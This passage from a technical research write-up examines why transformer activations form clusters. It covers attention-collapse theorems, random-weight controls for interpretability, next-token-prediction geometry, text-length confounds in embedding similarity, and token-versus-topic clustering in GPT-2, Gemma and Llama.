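Here $Z_i$ makes the weights sum to 1, and $P_i$ removes the part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere. In three or more dimensions, for any $\beta \geq 0$ and almost any starting positions, all the tokens converge to a single point. The theorem builds on earlier work on how systems such as coupled oscillators synchronise.

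The proof uses an energy, essentially the sum of $e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$ over all pairs of tokens, which rises as the tokens move and is highest when they all coincide. The tokens can also be at rest in other arrangements, such as two tokens at opposite poles, but these are unstable, and the slightest disturbance sends the tokens towards each other.

Before the collapse, the tokens can form several temporary clusters. At $\beta = 9$, a token's weighted average includes a perpendicular token at about 1/8,100 of the weight of one pointing the same way. Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly, and the resulting groups barely attract each other. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw randomly placed tokens settle into two clusters at $\beta = 4$ and three at $\beta = 9$, but could not explain this mathematically. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski,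 Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) later proved that tokens can stay near several clusters for an exponentially long time before they collapse.

In GPT-type models, a token's average covers only itself and earlier tokens. For this case, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* that the tokens converge to one point for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. That point is the starting position of the first token, which never moves because no tokens come before it. In one simulation, 200 tokens gathered into seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters had hardly moved by time 500.

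These results show that clusters can form from random points, without any content. It is less certain how far they apply to real transformers, because the theorems leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and assume infinitely many layers, while GPT-2 Small has twelve. They also assume that the value matrix is the identity, which isn't true of real models. Karagodin and colleagues examined the value matrices of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same weights at every layer, and found that the largest eigenvalue is negative in some attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step). According to their analysis, tokens should repel each other in this case.

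Some direct evidence of clustering comes from trained models. Geshkovski and colleagues ran one paragraph from Wikipedia through ALBERT XLarge and plotted the similarities between all pairs of tokens. More pairs approached a similarity of 1 towards the last layer, and running the model for twice as many layers strengthened the effect. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, Rigollet (2025) argues that the multi-cluster phase occurs in practice and is desirable, because a model can no longer tell tokens apart once they have all merged.

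### Trained and random models compared

A 2026 comparison tested these predictions on real models, including GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base, with both trained weights and random weights of the same overall size. The nine test texts, most of them 300 to 512 tokens long, included a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, a letter from 1861, an excerpt from the *Iliad*, a passage of Camus in French, Python code, mathematical LaTeX and a long row of full stops.

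They ran HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm, on the token vectors at each layer, using cosine distance and a minimum cluster size of two. About half of the tokens fell into clusters. Trained GPT-2 Large had slightly fewer clustered tokens than the random version, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The trained models had about 50 clusters each, and random GPT-2 Large had somewhat fewer than 35. In a text of 450 tokens, 50 clusters would average four or five tokens each, and some may be repetitions of one word.

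The share of tokens in clusters therefore did not reliably distinguish trained models from models with random weights. The models differed in how tightly their tokens were packed. By layer 5 of the random GPT-2 Large, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the trained version, almost all such pairs were within the same cluster. The activations of random ALBERT collapsed into fewer than two dimensions. In trained ALBERT Base, the tokens stayed spread out through the 12 layers it was trained with, and collapsed only when the experimenters ran it for more layers.

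*Part 1*, a companion post, reports that similar clusters appeared and changed at similar layers regardless of the text, which suggests that the weights and the architecture determined where this happened. The energy in the theorem generally rose from layer to layer in random models, as predicted, but did not rise steadily in any trained model. The post concludes that collapse is the architecture's default and that training counteracts it.

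That conclusion fits the data, but the comparison doesn't show that attention causes the collapse, because the experimenters also randomised the feed-forward layers, which the theorem leaves out. Also, with a minimum cluster size of two, any two tokens that happen to be close can count as a cluster. Scattered points that don't come from a model might therefore produce clusters too, and would be worth testing as a baseline.

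The tokens in GPT-2 Large with random weights did not fully collapse into one cluster, possibly because each layer has different weights and pulls them towards a different point. ALBERT repeats the same pull at every layer. A proof now shows that, in very deep random transformers, this kind of random variation between layers can prevent the tokens from merging completely.

### Random weights as a control

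Clusters appear even without training, so they are not by themselves evidence of meaning. Researchers who find that a model's activations cluster by topic should run the same texts through a version of the model with random weights and compare the clustering scores.

How researchers randomise the model affects what the control rules out. If a model with entirely random weights separates the topics, the cause must be which tokens the texts contain, how many and in what order, because such a model has no information that "league" and "goalkeeper" are related. Researchers can also keep the trained embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, and randomise everything else. If this version separates the topics but the fully random one doesn't, the trained embeddings are enough to explain the result. If only the fully trained model separates them, the later layers contribute something,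 though this could still be sensitivity to format or style.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models randomised in each of the two ways. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to describe each one from examples of text that activated it. They then tested whether the Llama model could use the description to recognise which tokens activate the feature.

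Descriptions of features from random models often scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, and narrowed as the models grew. This is mildly reassuring for work on small models, but that work still needs a comparison with random models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector. Much of the score therefore seems to come from each token having the same input vector wherever it appears.

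One feature from a fully random model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, which sounds like a concept even though the feature detects a string of letters.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

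$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In random models, entropy stayed low at every layer. In trained models it rose with depth, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Training had therefore added something that the usual scores missed. High entropy alone proves little, though, since the version with fresh noise had high entropy throughout.

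### Tokens in one text and clusters of texts

The collapse theorem and the 2026 comparison concern tokens within a single text, not groups of texts. A model processes each text independently, so the tokens in one football report do not affect those in another. Attraction between tokens therefore cannot directly explain why football reports cluster together.

It could have an indirect effect, because the point towards which a text's tokens move depends on the text. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues showed in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) that, in a related model, the initial tokens determine where the clusters form. Two football reports share many words, so they start with similar sets of vectors, which should still be similar after a modest number of layers. A random model can therefore produce topic clusters from shared vocabulary, without any knowledge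 of topics.

If all tokens converge to the position of the first, as in the theorem for GPT-type attention, two texts that both open with "The" would end up at the same point, whatever came next. No trained model converges this completely, but when a random model groups texts, their opening words are a possible cause worth checking.

### What next-token prediction adds

Training a language model to predict the next token gives it a reason to group texts that share no words. In the final layer, the model compares its vector for the context, $h_c$, with a learned vector $w_z$ for each word $z$ in the vocabulary. The predicted probability is

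$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{e^{w_z \cdot h_c}}{\sum_{v} e^{w_v \cdot h_c}}$$

If the same words follow two contexts equally often, an accurate model assigns those words the same probabilities in both, and the simplest way to do that is to give both contexts the same vector. Training therefore pushes the vectors for such contexts together.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive the geometry that results. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, containing 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 if it never does. They then subtract from each column its average. One of their illustrations uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". A smaller version has four words and four contexts:

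| | moves | eats | grows roots | lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| apple | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which splits the centred table $\tilde{S}$ into separate patterns:

$$\tilde{S} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Each pattern links a set of words, given by a column of $U$, to a set of contexts, given by a column of $V$. The matching number in $\Sigma$ is the pattern's strength. After long training, the word and context vectors point in the directions given by

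$$W = U\Sigma^{1/2}R, \qquad H = R^\top\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$$

where $R$ only rotates the space. The model never builds the table, but its vectors end up arranged as if it had decomposed it.

In the small example, "moves" and "eats" get identical vectors, and "grows roots" gets the opposite one. "Lives in water" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the first two and −0.30 with "grows roots". The stronger pattern (strength 1.82) separates animals from plants, and the other (0.67) mainly separates dog from trout. Everything in a plot of these contexts would come from a table of ones and zeros, yet the plot would seem to show that the model understands the difference between animals and plants.

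The derivation also predicts the order of learning. With a simplified loss function, the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength, so the model would need about 2.7 times as long to separate dog from trout as to separate animals from plants. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar order when they trained a two-layer transformer on the organism sentences with the usual loss. The model distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and finer categories, such as living in water, emerged between the 40th and the 200th.

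The derivation relies on strong assumptions. It treats every context vector as freely adjustable, whereas a transformer must compute it from the text. It also requires at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, and GPT-2 Small has far fewer. The table is a proxy for the exact limit of training, and this substitution has been proved valid only in symmetric cases, with experiments supporting it in others.

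### Results on TinyStories and WikiText-2

Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested the idea on natural text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They reduced each dataset to a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six words, then decomposed the resulting table directly.

Single patterns were mostly impossible to interpret. Grouping words by their combination of positive and negative values on the five to seven strongest patterns worked better. In TinyStories, this produced groups of past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. In WikiText-2, it produced months, numbers, units of measurement, and a mixed group of prepositions and conjunctions. K-means on the strongest patterns, with 32 clusters for TinyStories and 64 for WikiText-2, also found some of these categories.

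Contexts ending in phrases such as "want to" and "have to" had the same signs as infinitive verbs, and those ending in "was so" or "was very" had the same signs as descriptive adjectives. This matters for clusters of whole texts because the last token's activation in the final layer is the context vector. A football report and a recipe that both break off at "was very" could have similar activations, since an adjective is likely to follow in both. Averaging over all the tokens should reduce this effect, because topic influences word choice throughout a text.

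The TinyStories and WikiText-2 clusters came directly from the table, without a trained network, so they show that word statistics are enough to produce such groups, but not that a transformer produces them in the same way. The groups are mostly grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and short contexts. They found richer semantic groups in GPT-2, but they decomposed the model's own word vectors because the full table was impractical to build. That result is compatible with the derivation but does not test it closely. The evidence throughout is mainly word clouds that a reader can recognise as categories, without a score such as the ARI.

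### Meaning or word statistics?

There is a good case that these groups encode meaning. Linguists have long argued that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and methods that decompose tables of word counts have recovered semantic categories since at least 1990. Contexts can also group together without sharing any distinctive words, as "moves" and "eats" do, so the grouping doesn't depend only on matching strings. On this view, groups that come from statistics can still encode meaning, because a model can learn meaning from text only through statistics.

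The argument against treating the groups as meaning is that the statistics record what can come next, which is not the same as what a text means. In the example, "the organism that moves" and "the organism that eats" have different meanings but get identical vectors, because the same two words can follow both. Mostly the same words can also follow "Interest rates rose" and "Interest rates did not rise". Zhao and Thrampoulidis use "semantic" in a broad sense that includes tense and parts of speech, so their results don't settle whether the groups reflect meaning in a narrower sense.

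The answer depends on the kind of meaning. Word statistics may explain topic clusters, since topics differ in the words they make possible. Contradictions are harder to explain this way, because a model that predicts long texts well has to distinguish a rise in interest rates from the absence of one, as each makes different continuations likely. But in the derivation, the part of the geometry that grows without limit depends only on whether a word can follow, and differences in how likely it is can appear only in the part that stays finite. If real models behave similarly, a probe could detect a contradiction between two sentences in their activations even when the sentences appear close together in a cluster plot.

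## How text length creates clusters

Texts can cluster by length even when their content doesn't differ. This is easiest to see when researchers represent each text by the average of its token vectors. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over few, so long texts end up close together whatever they are about.

### What averaging does to random tokens

Suppose every token vector is a shared mean $\mu$ plus random noise $\varepsilon_t$, and the noise is independent for each token. Much of the noise then cancels in the average $m$ over $N$ tokens:

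$$m = \mu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \varepsilon_t, \qquad E\lVert m - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared size of one token's noise. The expected dot product of two averages is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, however many tokens the texts have. But the averages themselves shrink as the noise cancels, and cosine similarity divides by their size. With $r = \sigma^2 / \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, the cosine for texts of $N$ and $M$ tokens is about

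$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + r/N)(1 + r/M)}}$$

Let $r$ be 10, and compare texts of 10 tokens with texts of 100. In units of $\lVert\mu\rVert$, the distances are:

| Pair | Expected cosine | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Short and short | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Short and long | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Long and long | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The long texts form a tight ball around $\mu$, and the short ones are scattered about three times as far from $\mu$. A short text is closer to the long texts than to the other short ones, so its silhouette is −0.26, while a long text's is 0.57. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.16. If the football texts in an experiment had 10 tokens and the cooking texts had 100, the silhouette for topic would also be 0.16.

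K-means would not find these groups, because both have the same centre. HDBSCAN could separate them if the researcher allows it to return a single cluster. It would put the long texts in that cluster and label the short ones as noise.

The value of $r$ affects the cosines but not the silhouette, because changing the noise scales all three distances equally. An $r$ of 10 is probably too high for most models. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model of shared mean plus noise to study text encoders, and assumes that the spread of a text's tokens is at most twice the squared size of their average. With $r = 2$, the three cosines would be 0.83, 0.90 and 0.98. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.623 between tokens in GPT-2 Small, which implies an $r$ of about 0.6 and cosines of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. These differences are easy to overlook,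 but the silhouette would still be 0.16.

The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, that all texts share one mean and one level of noise, and that the space has enough dimensions to keep actual distances near their expected values. Independence is the least realistic assumption, since tokens in the same text, such as a football report, share a topic. If a tenth of the noise variance is common to all the tokens of a text, that part doesn't cancel, and the silhouette drops from 0.16 to 0.02. Even without any common noise, a larger difference in length can raise the average silhouette for equal groups only to about 0.35, so a silhouette of 0.5 would need another explanation.

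The derivation also applies to word-count vectors, because each is a sum of token vectors with a 1 for the token's own word and 0 elsewhere. A TF-IDF baseline can therefore show length clusters too. If activations and word counts produce the same clusters, both may reflect text length rather than vocabulary.

### The same comments at different lengths

Real texts show a length effect, though not exactly the one in the derivation. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. As length increased, the average rose steadily from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no consistent trend.

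Independent noise would have produced a steeper rise. If we choose $r$ to match the ten-word figures, the derivation predicts 0.993 for DeBERTa and 0.93 for BGE at 150 words. We would expect this shortfall if part of each comment's vector is specific to that comment and doesn't average out. The almost flat result for mpnet suggests that training a model to compare sentences can remove most of the effect, but BGE had similar training and was still sensitive to length.

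Comments that were naturally short or long followed the same pattern. With DeBERTa, random pairs of comments with fewer than 15 words each had an average cosine similarity of 0.879, and pairs with more than 120 words each averaged 0.970.

In an earlier study of two political forums, Liu reported that conservative users' comments had become more alike after December 2022, while liberal users' comments had changed much less. Liu and Shu asked whether length could explain this finding. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, after which their length stabilised. The shrinking lowered the average cosine similarity, which stopped falling when the length stabilised. A statistical model that extrapolated the earlier decline therefore showed an increase in similarity.

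A length-only placebo tested whether text length could produce the difference between the two groups. Every comment was replaced with a random one from the same length bin, drawn from all groups and months. Each bin's upper limit was about 1.4 times its lower limit. The swapped data kept each group's length distribution in each month but lost its topics, authors and political views. Over fifty repetitions, the average difference between the groups was 0.0072, compared with 0.0089 in the real data, so length alone reproduced 81% of the effect.

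The placebo is limited because short comments may differ from long ones in content as well as length. A second test addressed this by drawing every comment from one pool of 8,000 long comments and cutting each one to a length taken from the real data. Apart from the cutting, all groups and months then had the same mix of content. The test reproduced 78% of the effect under DeBERTa, 96% under BGE, and all of it under mpnet, where the original effect was much smaller.

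In a further simulation with text length held constant, the statistical test still gave a significant result in 10 to 15% of runs, rather than the nominal 5%. So the original finding would have been weak evidence even if the measure of similarity had been sound.

The result held on a second platform, where texts had grown longer. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity under DeBERTa rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release, while the placebo rose by 1.9 and 2.1. However, the direction of the length effect depended on the encoder, so longer texts don't always look more alike. Under mpnet, similarity between these answers fell with length up to about 40 words, and under BGE it hardly changed.

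These experiments measured how similar the texts in a group are, not whether topics form clusters. They still apply to clustering, since one topic can look more coherent than another just because its texts are longer.

### What remains after centring

In the derivation, subtracting the shared mean leaves only noise, so the expected cosine between any two texts is zero. But when Liu and Shu subtracted the corpus average from DeBERTa's activations, very short comments still resembled each other, and so did very long ones. The cosine between truncated comments was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

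This U-shape means that short and long comments have different average vectors. K-means can separate groups with different centres, so this is worse for clustering than the ball-and-shell arrangement in the derivation. Liu and Shu didn't isolate the cause. Many comments may use similar phrases in their first ten words, or the model may process early tokens differently from later ones.

### Length or varied content?

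Cutting comments to different lengths doesn't completely separate length from content, because the first 150 words of a comment contain more ideas and more distinct words than the first ten. Researchers disagree about which matters more. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that the vectors of longer texts collapse into a narrow region, and attributes this to length. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, that the main cause is the variety of content within a long text, which they call semantic shift.

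They tested this by building longer texts from single sentences in three ways: repeating one sentence up to ten times, joining consecutive sentences, or joining sentences picked at random from the whole collection. They measured the average cosine distance between the resulting texts. With the encoder bge-large and a collection of scientific abstracts, repetition reduced the distance only slightly. Joining consecutive sentences reduced it more, and joining random ones reduced it about three times as much as repetition did. The order was the same for two other encoders and for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

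The derivation predicts most of this. Repeating a sentence ten times multiplies $N$ by ten but adds no new noise, so the average doesn't change. Random sentences add nearly independent noise, which cancels out. The effect depends on the number of independent tokens, not the total number. The two explanations overlap because ordinary texts get longer by adding new material. Gao and colleagues make a good case that length is not the underlying cause, but length would still confound an experiment that compared short football reports with long recipes.

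Their own theorem about pooling shows that mixing each of $n$ vectors with randomly chosen others always reduces the average distance between them. When distance is measured by dot products, though, the reduction is at most $(1 - S)/n$, where $S$ is the original average similarity. For 1,000 sentences, that is at most 0.001 unless $S$ is negative. Nearly all of the drop in cosine distance must therefore come from the pooled vectors getting shorter, as in the derivation.

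The experiment also doesn't show whether the content has to vary in meaning or only in vocabulary. Random sentences differ in both, while repetition adds no variety in either. Separating the two would require long texts made of paraphrases, which vary the words but keep the meaning.

The derivation predicts that repeating a text has no effect, so the small effect of repetition needs another explanation. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a more extreme case. They trained MiniLM, a small encoder, to match pairs of short questions. The cosine similarity it gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when they repeated each question 100 times. TF-IDF gives a repeated text the same representation as the original.

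Their explanation is that the special token at the start of the input is not repeated, so it receives a smaller share of attention. The other tokens receive more, with the largest increase going to the most influential ones, which pull the rest towards them. In MiniLM without the extra training, however, repetition made texts look less alike. Almost all the questions used in that training were under 30 tokens long, so the trained model's response to repetition may occur only with much longer inputs.

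Crowding doesn't necessarily change which texts are neighbours. Gao and colleagues used single sentences to search the longer texts. When each text repeated one sentence ten times, the best match was almost always the text made from the search sentence. On the scientific abstracts, this was true for about 57% of searches when each text combined ten random sentences, and about 42% when it combined ten consecutive sentences. Consecutive sentences produced fewer correct matches than random ones even though they crowded the vectors less. One likely reason is that the consecutive texts overlapped, so up to ten of them contained the search sentence.

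### Position in GPT-style models

None of the encoders in these experiments is a GPT-style model read at its last token. The derivation doesn't apply directly to last-token pooling, although attention may still do some averaging inside the model. Length can also affect the last token's activation more simply, through the token's position, which is 10 in a 10-token text and 100 in a 100-token text.

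Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much position contributes. They ran passages of equal length through GPT-2 Small and split the activation of passage $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

The first part, $\mu$, is the overall average activation. $\text{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average activation for passage $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder, $\text{resid}_{c,t}$, includes information about the individual token.

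They compared the strongest direction of variation in the position part with the strongest direction in the activations as a whole. On web text, the ratio stayed above 0.97 up to layer 8, then fell to 0.63 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 12. A ratio near 1 means that position causes nearly all the variation along one of the model's strongest directions, though not necessarily nearly all the variation overall. Still, if texts differ widely in length, the main axis of a PCA plot of last-token activations from a middle layer of GPT-2 is likely to order them by length.

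The position vectors form a smooth curve, often a spiral, in about 11 of the 768 dimensions, so neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Texts of 10 and 12 tokens should therefore differ little in this part of their activations, but sets of texts with very different lengths could form separate clusters.

Position can affect averaged vectors too. A 10-token text averages the vectors for positions 1 to 10 and a 100-token text those for positions 1 to 100, so the mean that the derivation treats as shared varies with length. GPT-2's unusually long first-token vector increases this difference. If it were 30 times as long as the others, it would contribute 3 times their length to the average of a 10-token text and 0.3 times their length to that of a 100-token text. Texts would then separate by length along the direction of that vector. Song and Zhong left the first token out of their measurements,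 and researchers who average GPT-2 activations should usually do the same.

The passage averages, $\text{ctx}_c$, also formed clusters. When Song and Zhong took 32 passages of 128 tokens from each of four documents, the passages grouped by document. On web text, they measured an average cosine of 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between them. All the passages were equally long, so length can't explain these groups. Shared names and vocabulary might, since passages from one document have much more in common than their topic.

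The position and passage parts were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.05, so researchers can estimate $\text{pos}_t$ from a separate set of texts and subtract it from each last-token activation without removing much of what distinguishes the passages. This correction is promising for GPT-2, but Song and Zhong did not test it on clusters of last-token activations.

Position matters less in some other models than in GPT-2. The ratio averaged 0.84 over the layers of GPT-2, 0.30 in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, and 0.14 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is included only for comparison. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token at the start, whereas the other two models encode position during attention. Pythia and Llama 3.2 use the same method as Llama 2, so their last-token activations may depend less on length than GPT-2's, though the three models compared also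 differ in size and training data.

### Controlling for length

The most direct control is to cut all texts to the same number of tokens, as researchers often do with literary excerpts. This equalises the amount of averaging and the position of the last token. The limit should be in tokens rather than words, because code and rare words split into more tokens than ordinary prose. However, cutting discards text and can end a passage mid-phrase, which affects last-token activations. Texts below the limit have to be left out, because joining several to reach it would mix their content, which Gao and colleagues found crowds the vectors most.

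Stratifying by length keeps the texts whole. Researchers divide them into bands, compute the score within each band and average the results. The bands don't have to be very narrow, because in the derivation texts of 10 and 15 tokens have a silhouette of only 0.01, compared with 0.16 for texts of 10 and 100. But every topic needs enough texts in every band, and the top band often has no upper limit, so lengths within it can still vary widely.

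Liu and Shu used five bands, with limits at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They compared this with other corrections by re-estimating the difference between conservative and liberal users, in units of each measure's own month-to-month standard deviation:

| Correction | DeBERTa | mpnet | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Five length bands | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Regressing out the placebo | 0.59 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
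| Centring | 8.87 | 1.59 | 3.28 |
| Centring and three length bands | 3.05 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

With five bands, none of the three estimates differed significantly from zero. Centring alone made all three larger, although the DeBERTa estimate became very imprecise. With centring and three bands, the DeBERTa estimate was still significant.

Regressing length out means predicting each dimension of the activations from length and subtracting the prediction. This uses all the texts without dividing them into bands. However, a linear regression removes only steady shifts in the average vector as length increases, so it would not remove a U-shape. It would also leave the silhouette at 0.16 in the derivation, because short and long texts there have the same average and differ only in spread.

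Regressing out length can also remove part of a real topic difference if one topic tends to have longer texts. This risk is small when length and content are nearly unrelated. In one of the Reddit forums in 2019, length alone scored 0.51 at distinguishing conservative from liberal comments, where guessing scores 0.50. After Liu and Shu removed length from the activations, a classifier using them scored 0.69.

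A length-only placebo estimates how much of the silhouette score text length could produce, though it doesn't correct the score. For topic clusters, researchers would replace each text's activation with that of a random text of similar length, keep the original topic labels and recompute the silhouette. This requires no new runs of the model. If the real silhouette is 0.20 and the placebo averages 0.16, length is enough to explain most of the result.

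The placebo fails when topics and lengths coincide. If all the short texts are about football, every replacement for a football text is another football text, so the placebo reproduces the topic effect along with the length effect. Stratifying also fails, because no length band contains both topics, and regression can't separate the two effects. Researchers with such a dataset have to shorten the long texts or collect new ones.

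## Clusters built on tokens and vocabulary

Texts cut to the same length can still share words and punctuation. Two football reports of 100 tokens each still share "league" and "goalkeeper", and both may end in a full stop. Either similarity could make their activations more alike.

### Shared words and rare words

For averaged activations, we can write down the contribution of shared words exactly. At the bottom of GPT-2, each token has a looked-up vector $e_v$ plus a position vector. If token $v$ occurs $n_v$ times in a text of $N$ tokens, the text's average is

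$$\bar{x}_0 = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{N}\, e_v + \bar{p}_N$$

where $\bar{p}_N$ is the average position vector, which is the same for all texts of that length. The text enters this formula only through its word counts, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have identical averages. The word-count term stays in the average at higher layers unless a layer cancels it.

This average differs from TF-IDF in two ways. TF-IDF gives common words less weight, while the average counts "the", "of" and commas in full, so a recipe can differ from a football report partly because it has more commas. Related words can also have similar vectors $e_v$, so two texts can have similar averages even if they share no words.

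Token frequency can group texts too. When GPT-2 trains on a context with vector $h_c$, the update to the output vector of each word $z$ is proportional to

$$\big(\mathbb{1}[z \text{ comes next}] - p(z \mid c)\big)\, h_c$$

When a word almost never comes next, nearly every training update subtracts a small multiple of the context vector $h_c$ from the word's output vector. Anisotropy means that context vectors share a direction, so the output vectors of rare words should all move away from it. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its input, so rare tokens would start with a shared component regardless of their meaning. Medical and legal texts, which are both full of rare words, could then be closer to each other than to casual conversation. Pythia has separate input and output vectors, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

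### Reading a text at its last token

With last-token pooling, the final word can affect the distance between two texts more than their topics do. Suppose the last word accounts for 30% of the variance, roughly as in the models Houghton and colleagues studied, while topic accounts for 3% and everything else for 67%. If the total variance is 100, the average squared distance is about 2 × (30 + 67) = 194 between two texts on the same topic with different last words, and about 2 × (3 + 67) = 140 between two texts on different topics with the same last word. A football report that ends "early in the second half" would then typically be closer to a recipe that ends "cut each one in half" than to a football report with a different last word.

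Most prose ends in a full stop, so the last token is the same. Headlines, code and truncated passages usually don't, so a mixed collection can split by format. Cutting texts to equal length makes this worse, because the cut can fall on any token. Researchers can add the same closing token to every text so that the last token no longer differs. But attention also carries information from earlier tokens into the last token's activation, so the texts could still cluster by the word before the full stop.

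### Regions in Gemma and Llama

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, examined whether activations group mainly by token or by something broader. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes the activation space as a collection of regions. Each region has a centre and its own directions of variation, so an activation in region $k$ has the form

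$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre, $W_k$ contains ten directions, $z$ gives the activation's position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. K-means describes a cluster only by its centre.

The team first recorded 100 million token activations while each model read text from the Pile, a large public collection. They recorded at layers 6 and 18 of Gemma and layers 8 and 22 of Llama, about a third and two thirds of the way up each model. They then fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to each layer, for 12 mixtures in total. They ran k-means on 4 million activations to find the starting centres, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions and noise to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. For any activation, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that each region produced it.

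To interpret the regions, they sampled some from every mixture and gave GPT-5-mini 25 typical contexts from each region. It labelled a region narrow if the contexts shared one token or a fixed phrase, and broad if they covered a range of tokens within a theme. On 29 regions, three human annotators agreed perfectly with each other and with GPT-5-mini.

As the number of regions grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token type, meaning the token regardless of where it occurs, and Llama's cluster more by semantics.

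Any model is likely to shift somewhat towards narrow regions, because 1,000 regions are far too few to give every token its own. Llama's regions stayed broad even when there was room for many more single-token ones, which is more informative.

Breadth is only limited evidence that a region encodes meaning. One broad Llama region covered film genres, including "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". The model may represent genre, or these words may just have similar vectors because they occur among similar words. A region would also count as narrow if every context in it contained "bank" in the financial sense, even though it picked out one meaning of the word.

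Narrow regions also contained information about meaning. Directions within a Gemma region built around "developing" separated developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. A Llama region for "National" separated historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. The word's sense could therefore probably be decoded from an activation's position within the region, but an ordinary cluster plot would show one cluster for "developing".

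Regions often shared a theme with a nearby region. For 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, GPT-5-mini judged whether each of the three nearest regions had the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. A theme such as emotions can therefore extend over several regions, and treating those regions as separate clusters would understate how much of the geometry follows the theme. Repeating the check with randomly chosen regions in place of the nearest ones would show how much of this agreement depends on distance.

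Two models are too few to establish that larger models organise their activations more by meaning. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B also differ in normalisation, attention design, vocabulary and training data, any of which could explain the result. Fitting 12 mixtures doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same two models. A better test would fit the same mixtures to several sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data.

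### One token, several answers in GPT-2 Small

Whether activations cluster by token or by topic also depends on which part of the activation one examines. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divided GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions into subspaces, smaller sets of directions at right angles to each other, without specifying in advance what the method should find.

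The method rotates the space and cuts the new coordinates into blocks. In each block, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour, then adjusts the rotation to make these distances smaller:

$$\min_R \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \sum_n \big\lVert h_n^{(s)} - h_{n^*}^{(s)} \big\rVert$$

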